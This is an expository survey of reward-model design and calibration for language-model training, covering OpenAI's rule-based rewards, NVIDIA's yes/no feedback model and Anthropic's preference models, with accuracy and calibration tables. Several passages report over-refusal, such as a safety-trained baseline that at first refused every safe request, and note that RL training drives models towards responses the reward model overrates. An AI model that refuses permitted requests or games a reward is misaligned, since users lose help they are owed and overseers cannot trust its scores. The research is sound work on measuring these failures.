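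Weights can't correct for dependence between criteria that varies from reply to reply. Suppose two groups of replies all get 0.9 on each of the three criteria. If the flaws always coincide in one group and never do in the other, 90% of the first group are ideal but only 70% of the second. If the other features also match, the linear model must give both groups the same reward, and so must any more flexible model or calibration map with the same inputs. The developer would need new information, such as the grader's answer when asked directly whether the reply meets all three criteria. But Mu and colleagues split the policy into criteria because language models were more accurate on narrow questions than on broad ones.

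OpenAI's results show how much fitting the weights can compensate for a grader's errors when only the order of replies matters. The researchers tested graders of four sizes on prompts held out from the fitting and measured how often the total reward ranked a flawed reply above the ideal one. The smallest grader answered only 43.8% of the yes/no questions correctly, but after fitting, the total reward misordered just 5.2% of comparisons for hard refusals and 32.7% for safe requests. With the largest grader, these rates were 0.3% and 1.5%. Real replies are probably harder to rank, because the test replies were written to differ and the researchers had filtered them using the same criteria.

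The researchers also tried setting the weights by hand. They gave "ideal" a weight of 1, gave "disallowed content" −1 and gave the other classes values in between, then multiplied everything by ten. Errors in the class probabilities then pass straight into the reward. In a test on medium-sized language models, this version avoided disallowed content in 98.6% of replies but refused 12.3% of safe requests. With fitted weights, the figures were 94.5% and 6.3%. (Two column headings in the paper's appendix are swapped, as its text makes clear.) The difference may come more from the size of the weights than from errors in the class probabilities, because multiplying by ten makes the safety reward much stronger relative to helpfulness.

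### How accurate the grader was

The table shows the percentage of the researchers' labels that each grader matched, for six of the 21 criteria and on average.

| Criterion | Smallest grader | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening language | 2.9 | 97.6 | 97.7 | 99.6 |
| Disallowed content | 7.4 | 92.5 | 92.9 | 96.9 |
| States inability to comply | 5.6 | 94.4 | 29.1 | 98.3 |
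| Contains a short apology | 38.5 | 60.9 | 66.9 | 90.9 |
| Adds content beyond a brief refusal | 91.7 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 88.8 |
| Answers the request fully | 37.0 | 61.8 | 64.6 | 82.9 |
| Mean of all 21 | 43.8 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 93.6 |

For each of these six criteria, the accuracies of the two smallest graders add up to about 100%, most likely because one answered "yes" to nearly everything and the other "no". Their scores would then mostly reflect how common each feature is. If about 7.5% of the labelled replies contain disallowed content, a grader that always answers "no" is right 92.5% of the time. The large grader's 96.9% is only 4.4 percentage points higher, although that gain removes more than half of the remaining errors.

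Accuracy also doesn't measure calibration, which matters here because the products depend on the probabilities themselves. Mu and colleagues report no ECE or Brier score for the criteria or the classes. They had a probability and a human label for each criterion, so they could have drawn reliability diagrams, though the rarest criteria would have had only a few positive examples.

Small error rates on individual criteria also add up. At the large grader's accuracies on the 14 criteria in the hard-refusal classes, it would get all 14 answers right for 41% of replies if its errors were independent. Without independence, the share could be anywhere from 15% to 83%. The reward can still rank replies well, because the linear model adds up many features and one wrong answer rarely reverses a large gap. But a class probability built from 14 answers is a much weaker basis for a threshold than one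 might expect from the 93.6% average accuracy.

### What the trained models did

Mu and colleagues trained a large language model with the reward and compared it with two others, one trained only on helpfulness data and one also trained on human comparisons about safety. Members of the research team then judged the replies without knowing which model had written them.

| Model | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
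|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety feedback | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it is low if either one is. The model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, against 91.7 for the one trained on human feedback, entirely because it refused fewer safe requests. The human-feedback model was safer. The model trained only on helpfulness data, with no safety data, scored 95.8, just 1.3 points below rule-based rewards. That gap was wider on unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, where 69.3% of the helpfulness-only model's replies had no disallowed content, compared with 96.0% for rule-based rewards and 99.8% for human feedback. These figures are based on the grader's own criteria, so they are not fully independent of the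 training signal.

The human-feedback baseline also depended on how the researchers collected its data. Its first version refused every safe request in the test because only a third of the training examples for safe requests included a refusal marked as bad. The researchers added more examples of bad refusals before the comparison. A reward can also lead to a good F1 score without producing accurate probabilities.

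For GPT-5, OpenAI stopped training models mainly on whether to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, one for the reply's safety and one for its helpfulness. An unsafe reply gets zero however helpful it is. Multiplying the scores doesn't require them to be independent, because the product sets the reply's reward and doesn't estimate a joint probability. If someone read two scores of 0.9 as probabilities, however, their product of 0.81 would assume independence, and the true joint probability could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9.

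### Criteria that do not apply

Some yes/no questions have no sensible answer. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, had the language model Llama 3 70B rate replies against 100 safety rules. When they asked for a score between 0 and 1, the model nearly always returned 0, 0.5 or 1, so they used its probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead. These probabilities fluctuated when a rule was irrelevant to the conversation, for example when a rule about protecting animals was applied to a question about cybercrime. They do not report how large the fluctuations were.

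To fix this, they allowed a third answer, "irrelevant", and used P(yes) − P(no) as the score. Suppose a forced choice between "yes" and "no" arbitrarily gives one reply 0.6 for "yes" and another 0.4. With the third answer, the first reply might get 0.03 for "yes", 0.02 for "no" and 0.95 for "irrelevant". Its score would then be 0.01, so the rule would have almost no effect on the comparison.

This works for adding scores, but the result is no longer a probability, so it can't be used in a product. A score of zero can mean either that the rule is irrelevant or that the grader is evenly split between yes and no. Dividing P(yes) by P(yes) + P(no) would give a probability again, but in the example it brings back the arbitrary 0.6. Leaving the criterion out of the product is safer when "irrelevant" is the likely answer.

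Mu and colleagues deal with part of the problem by choosing criteria according to the response type. Empathy, for instance, is a criterion for an ideal reply only in soft refusals. This depends on labelling the response type correctly. If the system mistakes a safe request for an unsafe one, it marks down a good answer for lacking an apology. People agreed with 85% of the automatic "comply" labels, 90% of those for hard refusals and 96% of those for soft refusals.

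Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer makes sense only if the reply gives medical advice. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) multiply the score for such a criterion by the probability that its condition holds. If the judge gives "omits a disclaimer" 0.9 and "gives medical advice" 0.2, the penalty's score becomes 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. When a criterion depends less strictly on its condition, as with credit for using evidence when the facts may be wrong, a failed condition removes only part of the score.

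Lv and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on each version of the reward. The average score on three benchmarks was 66.4 with a plain weighted sum, 64.0 when a failed condition switched a criterion off completely, and 72.6 with the gradual version. Writing the condition into the criterion's wording and then using a plain sum gave 69.9, which is over half of the gradual version's improvement over the plain sum. They note that the judge's scores may not be calibrated, in which case the 0.18 is a reasonable discount but not a probability.

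### Averaging yes/no answers

*AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) averages yes/no answers instead of multiplying them. A reasoning model explains why one reply in a pair is better, extracts general rules from its explanations and merges duplicates. During training, a smaller model answers yes or no for each rule, and the reward is the fraction of rules that the reply satisfies. *AUTORULE* adds this fraction to the score of an ordinary reward model.

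Averaging the probabilities doesn't require the criteria to be independent. If three criteria each have a 0.9 probability of being met, the expected fraction met is 0.9 whether failures always occur together or never do. But an equally weighted average counts every failure the same. With ten rules, a polite reply containing instructions for a bomb could score 0.9, the same as a harmless reply that lacks an apology.

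Developers can change the weights without going back to multiplication. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives less weight to rules whose ratings are spread evenly over the scale, because these rules predicted human preferences less well. Across ten rules, the correlation between how evenly ratings were spread and how well they predicted preferences was as strong as −0.96 on one dataset. A rule that gives every reply the same rating would get the highest weight under this scheme, but it would never affect a comparison.

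Another option is to give credit for a group of criteria only if the reply meets all of them, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes. The system has a definite yes or no for each criterion, so it can check whether all are met without multiplying probabilities. The paper assumes independence only in a simplified analysis of the incentives this rule creates. However, one wrong verdict can make the reply lose credit for the whole group.

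Definite answers also discard the grader's uncertainty. Wang and Xiong asked the model for the same verdicts 100 times on 36 replies, with random sampling left on. The more common answer came up in 83.6% of runs for one set of rules and 82.5% for the other. They consider this consistent enough for a reward, but about one verdict in six still differs from the model's usual answer. With 25 rules and the same randomness during training, the fraction would typically vary by about 0.07 between runs on the same reply. The system multiplies the fraction by ten, so the reward would vary by about 0.7 points. Reading the probability of "yes" directly, as Mu and colleagues do, removes this noise.

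Wang and Xiong's trained model won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 after a correction for length, against 16.8% for the best baseline. For this training, they changed the question so that a reply satisfied a rule only if it was also concise. A long reply can therefore fail every rule at once, so the average partly measures length even when the rules are about something else.

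## NVIDIA's binary feedback model: criteria taken from human comments

Researchers at NVIDIA took their criteria from comments that people had already written about AI responses, whereas OpenAI's researchers wrote theirs by hand to fit a policy. *RLBFF* ("reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback"; Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) turned the comments into yes/no labels and trained a reward model to predict them. The model takes a prompt, a response and a criterion of the user's choice, such as "clarity", and estimates whether the response meets it.

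### From comments to labels

The comments come from HelpSteer3-Feedback, a public dataset with 40,821 prompts and two responses to each. More than 7,000 annotators took part, and each response has up to three comments of two to ten sentences. For example, one annotator noted that a response fixed some code but should have added an inline comment to the line it changed, which becomes the label "includes inline comments: no".

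1. A language model, DeepSeek V3, lists the criteria that a comment mentions. For each one, it quotes the supporting words and answers "yes", "no" or "partially".
2. A program drops any criterion whose quotation doesn't roughly match the comment, which removed 2.2% of them. The researchers added the quotations because the model often invented criteria without them.
3. They also drop "helpfulness", which is an overall verdict and made up 4.5% of the criteria.
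4. They drop the criteria marked "partially", 13.8% of the total, because the word could mean anything from 10% to 90%. Of the rest, 64.6% are "yes".
5. A criterion stays only if every other annotator of the same response mentioned a similar one. Annotators use different words for the same quality, so a second model scores how close two criteria are in meaning, and the score has to exceed 0.8.

The last step cut 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000, or 33,000 after counting the three annotators' versions of a criterion as one.

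Three volunteers checked 126 of the labels against the comments. The majority agreed with both the criterion and its answer in 88.9% of cases. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among raters and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.447. Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if one answer is very common. For example, if the volunteers said "yes" 85% of the time, they would agree 75% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.447 would mean they actually agreed 86% of the time.

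The volunteers checked only whether the labels matched the comments, not whether the comments were right about the responses. Extraction errors make a calibrated model's predictions less extreme. If 11% of the labels were reversed, a response that every annotator called clear would be labelled "yes" only 89% of the time, and the best prediction would be 0.89.

### The reward

The reward is

R = log P(yes) − log P(no)

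The score is the logit of P(yes) if the model gives almost no probability to words other than "yes" and "no". In NVIDIA's (2025) description of the released model, the prompt is "What is 1+1?" and the criterion is "correctness". The response "1+1=2" scores 4.875 and "1+1=3" scores −4.875, which correspond to probabilities of 0.992 and 0.008.

Wang and colleagues prefer the logit to the plain probability because of its effect on training with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Both rewards are highest for the same response, but the logit magnifies differences near 0 and 1. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the reward, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70. In a simulation, responses with a probability above 0.99 had 3.3 times the average influence on training with the logit and 1.9 times with the plain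 probability. With the logit, training reinforces only the few best responses when nearly all responses to a prompt are good, and mainly pushes the language model away from the few worst when nearly all are bad.

The logit gives the most weight to the probabilities that are hardest to check. In logits, the gap between 0.99 and 0.999 is as large as the gap between 0.5 and 0.91, but it takes hundreds of labels to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 0.1%.

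A second version of the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The first version learns to predict the word "yes" or "no", which normally means minimising log loss, a strictly proper scoring rule. The reasoning version's training reward is the logit itself, presumably with the sign reversed when the label is "no". If the label is "yes" with probability 0.7, the expected reward is 0.7 × logit − 0.3 × logit, or 0.4 × logit, which keeps growing even after the model's predicted probability of "yes" passes 0.7.

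If either "yes" or "no" is not among the 20 most likely next words, the reward is −50. Wang and colleagues write that this improves calibration by penalising very low probabilities for either word. Taken literally, the rule can also give −50 to a response that the model is almost sure meets the criterion, because "no" may then drop out of the top 20.

### What the benchmarks measure

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the better response higher. The Bradley–Terry model learned from comparisons of similar prompts and responses.

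| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Yes/no | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Yes/no with reasoning | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test whether a model prefers correct responses. The researchers chose a criterion for each category of task, which helped the yes/no models' scores. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, the version without reasoning scored 81.9% on RM-Bench and 70.9% on JudgeBench, still better than Bradley–Terry.

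For the reasoning problems in JudgeBench, the researchers chose "ethical compliance" as the criterion. The model got 74.5% of the pairs right with it, compared with 69.4% with "accuracy of information". An ethics score that is good at finding correct reasoning probably also reflects the general quality of the response, so it is doubtful that the score matches how often people would call the response ethical.

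The researchers built PrincipleBench to test other qualities, such as clarity and lack of repetition. It has 487 pairs in which all three annotators agreed that one response met a criterion and the other did not. The yes/no model judged about ten more pairs correctly than the Bradley–Terry model, even though the Bradley–Terry model never saw the criterion. The benchmark also leaves out every case on which the annotators disagreed, where a calibrated model should give an intermediate probability.

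Training the language model Qwen3-32B with the reasoning version as the reward model raised its score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests, from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with the Bradley–Terry model raised it to 47.5. Wang and colleagues do not report an ECE or Brier score for any of these models.

### Comparing scores across prompts

Wang and colleagues argue that a Bradley–Terry score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt, whereas a yes/no answer is meaningful by itself. As with the chosen-or-rejected classifier, adding the same amount to every score changes the yes/no loss but not the Bradley–Terry loss, so yes/no labels fix the zero point of the scale.

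The three benchmarks only compare responses to the same prompt, so they cannot test whether scores are comparable across prompts. On the page for *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, an earlier model based partly on Bradley–Terry, NVIDIA warns users not to compare scores between prompts. The page for the yes/no model has no such warning, but NVIDIA explains there what a higher score means only "for the same prompt".

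In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on search results. For each query, a language model compared the documents found, and the researchers fitted a separate set of Bradley–Terry scores. The same model then answered five yes/no questions about every document, such as whether it directly answers the query. The researchers used these answers to find a shift and a multiplier for each query's scores, which raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. The multipliers varied about threefold across queries, so the original scores differed in spread as well as zero point.

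This is good evidence that shared yes/no questions can put scores on a common scale. But Schmidt and colleagues asked the same five questions about every document and fitted a correction for each query, and *RLBFF* does neither. Their probabilities also matched the language model's own answers (ECE 0.017) better than they matched 7,080 human grades (ECE 0.054).

A model can be miscalibrated even when it answers an absolute question. Suppose it gives "clarity" a probability of 0.8 for equal numbers of responses about cooking and tax law, and that people find 90% of the cooking responses and 70% of the tax responses clear. Overall, 80% are clear, so the model passes a calibration test on the combined set, even though the two rates differ by 20 percentage points. To show that scores are comparable across prompts, a developer would have to test calibration separately for each kind of prompt.

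### What the filters do to probabilities

Of every 1,000 extracted criteria, about 557 are "yes", 305 are "no" and 138 are "partially". With the partial cases removed, a calibrated model gives "yes" an average probability of 64.6%, although only 55.7% of the original criteria were fully met. Counting each partial case as half a "yes" would give 62.6%. Because the training data include no responses labelled partly clear, the model isn't trained to give such responses middling scores.

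Dropping cases on which people disagree has a larger effect. Suppose each of three raters independently has an 80% chance of calling a response clear. All three say "yes" 51.2% of the time and "no" 0.8% of the time. If the developer keeps only the unanimous cases, 98.5% of the remaining labels are "yes". A model that learns these labels perfectly will predict 0.985, but an ordinary rater says "yes" only 80% of the time.

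| Chance that one rater says "yes" | Cases kept | Share of "yes" among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 28% | 0.771 |
| 0.7 | 37% | 0.927 |
| 0.8 | 52% | 0.985 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 0.999 |

The filter turns each probability p into p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³), which multiplies its logit by three. Platt scaling with an α of one third would undo this, but fitting it requires labels that include the contested cases. A majority vote would keep all the cases and exaggerate the probabilities less, turning 0.8 into 0.896.

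The distortion depends on why the model is uncertain. The filter causes overconfidence only when raters disagree about the same response. If they would all agree about any given response, and the model can't identify which responses are clear, the filter removes nothing and the 0.8 doesn't change.

Wang and colleagues required unanimous answers for PrincipleBench and for a comparison model trained only on helpfulness. For the main dataset, they describe matching the names of the criteria but do not say whether the answers also had to match. Matching names alone can distort the probabilities too, because people tend to mention a quality when it stands out. Suppose 80 of 100 responses are clear, and each annotator mentions clarity for a quarter of the clear responses and half of the unclear ones. One annotator's comments then produce 30 labels, of which 20, or 67%, are "yes". If three annotators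 comment independently, all three mention clarity for an average of 1.25 clear responses and 2.5 unclear ones, so only 33% of the remaining labels are "yes". If annotators were more likely to praise clarity than to complain about its absence, the share of "yes" labels would be too high instead.

The researchers chose the similarity threshold of 0.8 after spot checks because it matched synonyms without requiring the same words. They then trained models with thresholds of 0.7, which kept 95,000 labels, and 0.9, which kept 11,000. Both models did worse on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. A different threshold might do better in a test of calibration on ordinary comments.

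*CalibratedRubric* (2026) keeps a criterion if AI judges agree on it often enough, and it needs no human labels. But AI judges can agree on a wrong answer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the most confident mistakes made by Jev, a model that gives probabilities without writing text, on criteria with several quality levels. Three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases. If their errors were independent, they would have done so about half the time.

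### Calibrating 1,414 criteria

The 33,000 labels cover 1,414 distinct criteria, an average of 23 each. Clarity, accuracy and relevance are the most common, and most of the others have far fewer labels than average. Even with 23 labels, an estimate of how often responses meet a criterion has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. NVIDIA set aside only about 5% of the responses for testing, so if the labels split in the same proportion, a calibration map fitted to the held-out labels would have roughly one per criterion.

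The practical alternative is to use one calibration map for all criteria, as with classifiers that have many classes. This assumes that a score of 2 means the same chance of a "yes" for "clarity" as for "avoidance of repetition". A compromise would be to fit a separate correction for each criterion and pull it towards the shared one, as Raj did for raters.

Wang and colleagues' study of class imbalance suggests that the share of "yes" labels varies a lot between criteria. To test whether the surplus of "yes" labels mattered, they randomly discarded labels until each criterion had equal numbers of "yes" and "no". About 16,000 of the 33,000 labels remained. If 64.6% of the labels for every criterion had been "yes", about 23,000 would have remained, which means many criteria must be more lopsided than that. Some of the loss comes from criteria with a single label, which cannot be balanced. A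 model can learn the usual "yes" rate for a common criterion, but for a rare one it has to estimate the rate from criteria with similar names.

Balancing the labels lowered accuracy on RM-Bench from 83.6% to 81.5% and left accuracy on JudgeBench unchanged at 76.3%. The researchers conclude that the label imbalance does little harm. They argue that it mostly adds a constant to the reward, which GRPO removes when it compares responses to the same prompt.

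The constant still matters to anyone who reads the score as a probability. Balancing the labels from 64.6% "yes" to 50% lowers the logit by about 0.6, which turns a score of 0.90 into 0.83. For a criterion with 90% "yes" labels, balancing lowers the logit by 2.2 and turns 0.90 into 0.50. Because the constant differs between criteria, a single shared map cannot correct for it.

In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores vary between criteria. They used the same formula as *RLBFF*, with the language model Mistral-7B as the judge and a dataset that has a true label for every criterion. For each criterion, they calculated the gap between the average score of responses that met it and the average score of those that did not. The gap averaged 22.0, with a standard deviation of 9.3. Some of the spread is probably noise, since each gap comes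 from one group of responses. If the gap is 22 and the scores are centred on zero, typical scores are 11 and −11, which as logits correspond to probabilities of 0.99998 and 0.00002. Yet the judge's error rates on met and unmet criteria added up to about 29%, so its scores were far too extreme to read as logits.

Fan and colleagues then used the true labels to shift and stretch the scores so that every criterion had the same gap. This made the rankings worse. The share of groups in which the judge ranked every response correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% with logits, and from 74.6% to 71.7% with probabilities. Calibration often does the opposite of this stretching, so the result doesn't count against calibrating each criterion. If a judge can barely tell whether a response meets a criterion, stretching magnifies the noise along with the small gap, whereas a calibration map would move every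 probability towards the criterion's overall "yes" rate.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared graders' probabilities directly with human labels. They tested Jev and a similar model, Perplexity's Decider, on students' chemistry answers (RiceChem) and on chatbot replies about health (HealthBench).

| Grader and dataset | "Yes" verdicts | "Yes" labels | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, RiceChem | 67.9% | 59.5% | 80.1% | 0.056 |
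| Decider, RiceChem | 62.9% | 59.5% | 80.0% | 0.084 |
| Jev, HealthBench | 60.1% | 53.7% | 77.3% | 0.070 |
| Decider, HealthBench | 64.0% | 53.7% | 71.9% | 0.148 |

Both graders output "yes" too often. Jev's probabilities were still informative. Its answers were wrong nearly half the time when the probability was within 0.1 of 0.5, and less than 10% of the time when it was below 0.1 or above 0.9. The Decider was overconfident at both ends of the probability scale on HealthBench.

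Each ECE pools all the criteria in a dataset, so errors on one criterion can cancel errors on another. Accuracy figures for individual criteria suggest that this could happen. Rao and Callison-Burch added definitions of "met" and "unmet" to Jev's question, which raised Jev's accuracy on 5 of HealthBench's 34 criteria, lowered it on 9 and left it unchanged on 20. Accuracy on one criterion rose from 39.1% to 82.6%. Accuracy on another, which requires a response to contain no harmful inaccuracies, fell by 30.8 points, perhaps because the definition of "met" refers to something being present. These changes were measured on 4 to 25 labels per criterion, too few for a reliability diagram. The full RiceChem set has 8,392 labels for 27 criteria, or about 310 each, which is enough for a rough calibration test of each criterion.

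## Anthropic's preference models: calibration against human comparisons

Anthropic had already published a calibration test against human choices in 2022, whereas OpenAI and NVIDIA reported no calibration figures for their yes/no models. Bai and colleagues trained reward models, which they call preference models, with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two responses at each turn. In helpfulness conversations, they picked the more helpful response. In harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which counted as the worse one. The main dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

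To test calibration, the researchers held back 35% of the comparisons and plotted accuracy (how often crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring response) against the difference between the two scores. If the Bradley–Terry probabilities are right, accuracy should be 73% when the difference is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed this curve very closely. Models trained on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident, meaning crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than predicted.

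These probabilities reflect the choices of a small group of people. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, so a model calibrated to the crowdworkers' choices may not be calibrated to the researchers'.

### Pooling two kinds of judgement

The plot for the combined model mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and a small error in the mixture can hide a larger one in either part. Suppose the score differences are exactly right for helpfulness but should be 1.5 times as large for harmlessness. For pairs with a difference of 1, the numbers would be:

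| Comparisons | Model's probability | After one shared calibration map | Crowdworkers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 73.1% | 75.8% | 73.1% |
| Harmlessness | 73.1% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Both together | 73.1% | 75.8% | 75.8% |

The combined curve looks underconfident by 2.7 percentage points, but the error for harmlessness is 8.7 points. A shared calibration map that fully corrects the combined curve makes the helpfulness probabilities wrong and leaves the harmlessness probabilities six points too low. If the helpfulness scores had been a little too extreme, the two errors could have cancelled and the combined plot would have shown nothing wrong.

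The paper's plot combines the two kinds of comparison, so the cause of the underconfidence is unknown. There is reason to expect their calibration to differ, because preference models trained on one quality did much worse than chance on the other. Separate calibration maps would solve the problem for data from two different tasks, but they are harder to use on ordinary conversations, where one request can involve both qualities.

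### When the winner always comes first

Expected calibration error (ECE) is misleading when a dataset always lists the preferred response in the same position. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out that on such data, only a model that is always right and fully certain can get an ECE of zero.

The one-sided ECE can even give the worse of two models a better score. Suppose two models each pick the winner in 70% of pairs. One always gives its choice a probability of 0.7, which is perfectly calibrated, and the other always gives 0.99.

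| Probability given to the model's choice | ECE, winner always first | ECE, both orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.304 | 0.29 |

If the winner is always listed first, a calibrated model that is 70% confident on every pair gives the winner 0.7 in 70% of pairs and 0.3 in the rest, while the observed frequency is 1 in both bins. The ECE then equals the average absolute error, which overconfidence can lower. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* compares five methods on one-sided labels, so its ECE ranking may partly reflect which methods are most certain. Its Brier scores don't have this problem, because swapping the two items leaves the squared error unchanged.

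Entering every pair in both orders, as *RewardUQ* does, fixes this. For the calibrated model, 100 pairs become 200 entries, 100 of which have a probability of 0.7. The first response won in 70 of these and lost in 30, so the observed frequency is 70%. But the additional entries are copies, so any margin of error should still be based on 100 labels. Bai and colleagues avoided the problem differently, by measuring how often the response with the higher score won.

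### Model size and starting point

*RewardUQ* compared four kinds of reward model that estimate their own uncertainty. The researchers built them on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or on versions of Qwen3 that other developers had trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They tested the models on RewardBench, where the better answer is fixed in advance, so the results do not measure agreement with new human votes.

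Small models mostly gave probabilities near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident when they gave more extreme ones. Larger models were more overconfident, and the paper attributes the diminishing returns from extra size on its overall score to this. Starting from a model already trained on preferences raised accuracy and the share of pairs the model got right with confidence. The benefit was greatest for methods that keep the language model fixed and train only a small scoring layer on top. ECE typically stayed below 0.10 regardless of size or starting point.

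The way the researchers chose training settings may have hidden larger differences in calibration. They considered only settings that gave an ECE of at most 0.05 on separate data, then picked those with the best overall score. This would have removed many badly calibrated versions before the comparison began.

The models also give upper and lower limits for each preference probability, and these limits can be unreliable even when the probability itself is accurate. One method trains 20 small scoring networks and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Its limits were much less reliable for the general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters than for smaller ones. Such a method also needs a fixed zero point for the scores. If one network gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, and another gives them 12 and 11, both networks predict the same preference, but the spread in their scores looks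 like great uncertainty. Training therefore includes a penalty that keeps each pair's scores centred on zero.

A lower ECE does not necessarily mean a better model. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that adding noise to the labels of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, reduced the ECE on RewardBench examples. This is probably because noisy labels shrink the differences between scores, which improves the calibration of an overconfident model without making it better at choosing the better response.

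### Three ways to calibrate a reward model

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calibrated existing preference models with histogram binning. *WildReward* used Platt scaling, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trained a model called OPRM to grade answers. The three papers calibrate different probabilities against different labels, so their results cannot be ranked.

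| Work | Calibration method | What the probability describes | Test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Histogram binning | One response is preferred to another | Recorded choices, treated as human votes |
| *WildReward* | Platt scaling | The model's choice between two responses is right | Fixed right answers |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Training on grades | A response is bad, normal or good | Fixed grades, checked by GPT-4o and people |

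Liu and colleagues needed preference probabilities to work out how many labels a company must check to detect a careless annotator. In their model, an annotator judges a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest. If careful annotators would prefer A with probability p, the label favours A with probability

1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

For p = 0.9 and η = 0.8, this is 0.82. A reward model calibrated to these labels would also give 0.82, because the labels include the coin flips.

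Careless annotators are hard to detect when p is close to one half, since careful labels then look like coin flips too. Liu and colleagues calculated that a company would need to check between 100 and 500 labels per annotator on three of their four datasets, and far fewer on the fourth, Skywork, where most pairs have a clear winner. These figures may be too pessimistic where they rest on calibrated models, because a calibrated model can make people seem evenly split when they are not. For example, if a model can't tell apart two equally common kinds of pair with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it might give both a probability of 0.5 and still be calibrated.

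*WildReward* is a reward model trained on 186,000 responses, with grades inferred from what users wrote next. Its ECE on RM-Bench was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for another reward model, ArmoRM. The researchers fitted the calibration curve on one half of the benchmark and tested it on the other, so the result does not show how well it would work on other prompts. Accuracy was 87% on the pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.2, which were about half of the total, compared with 77% or 78% on all pairs, depending on the size of the model.

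The fitted curve has the form σ(a × difference + b). For preferences between A and B, the shift b should be zero. With b = 0.4, if two responses had equal scores, whichever came first would get a 60% chance of beating the other.

OPRM gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. To compare two answers, it adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which the first has the higher rating. If each answer has a 50% chance of a 7 and a 50% chance of an 8, each has a 25% chance of winning, and there is a 50% chance of a tie. Calculating the probability of a forced choice requires a rule for dividing the ties.

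The expected calibration error (ECE) test on RewardBench groups individual ratings into three grades rather than comparing pairs. The basic version of OPRM had an ECE of 10.62%, and extra training on answers labelled bad, normal or good reduced it to 5.18%. If ECE measures confidence in the most likely grade, and all of the error is overconfidence, then average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which is about 96% for both the basic version and the best one. The improvement in calibration would then come entirely from higher accuracy.

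### Why calibration can wear off

Even a good calibration map can become inaccurate once developers use the reward model in training, because reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses. The original data contain few comparisons between such responses.

Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a preference model on each half. They then trained language models on the scores from one preference model and checked the results with the other. The two preference models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the preference model used for training gave higher average scores. This test can miss errors that both preference models share.

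In a more direct test, crowdworkers compared versions of the language model from different stages of training. The researchers expressed the results as Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings gives the expected win rate. The preference model predicted much larger improvements than the crowdworkers' choices showed.

Much of the gap arose because the predictions and the crowdworkers' test used different conversations. For the predictions, the language model added one response to a conversation that other models had written. In the crowdworkers' test, the models being compared had also written every earlier response. Scoring the crowdworkers' actual conversations removed a significant part of the gap.

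Another possible cause is that score differences do not add up. If A scores 2 points more than B, and B scores 2 points more than C, the formula gives 88% for each comparison and 98% for A against C. Bai and colleagues expect the true figure for A against C to be lower, even if the first two are correct. A plot made mostly from small differences would not show this.

Anthropic's researchers responded by collecting new comparisons for about five weeks. Roughly every week, they gave crowdworkers new language models, added the resulting choices to the data and retrained the preference models. The final preference model was right on 74% of comparisons between responses from the original language model, but only 67% of those from models trained with reinforcement learning. Lower accuracy alone does not mean worse calibration. Two good responses are often hard to tell apart, and a calibrated model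 would then give probabilities closer to one half.

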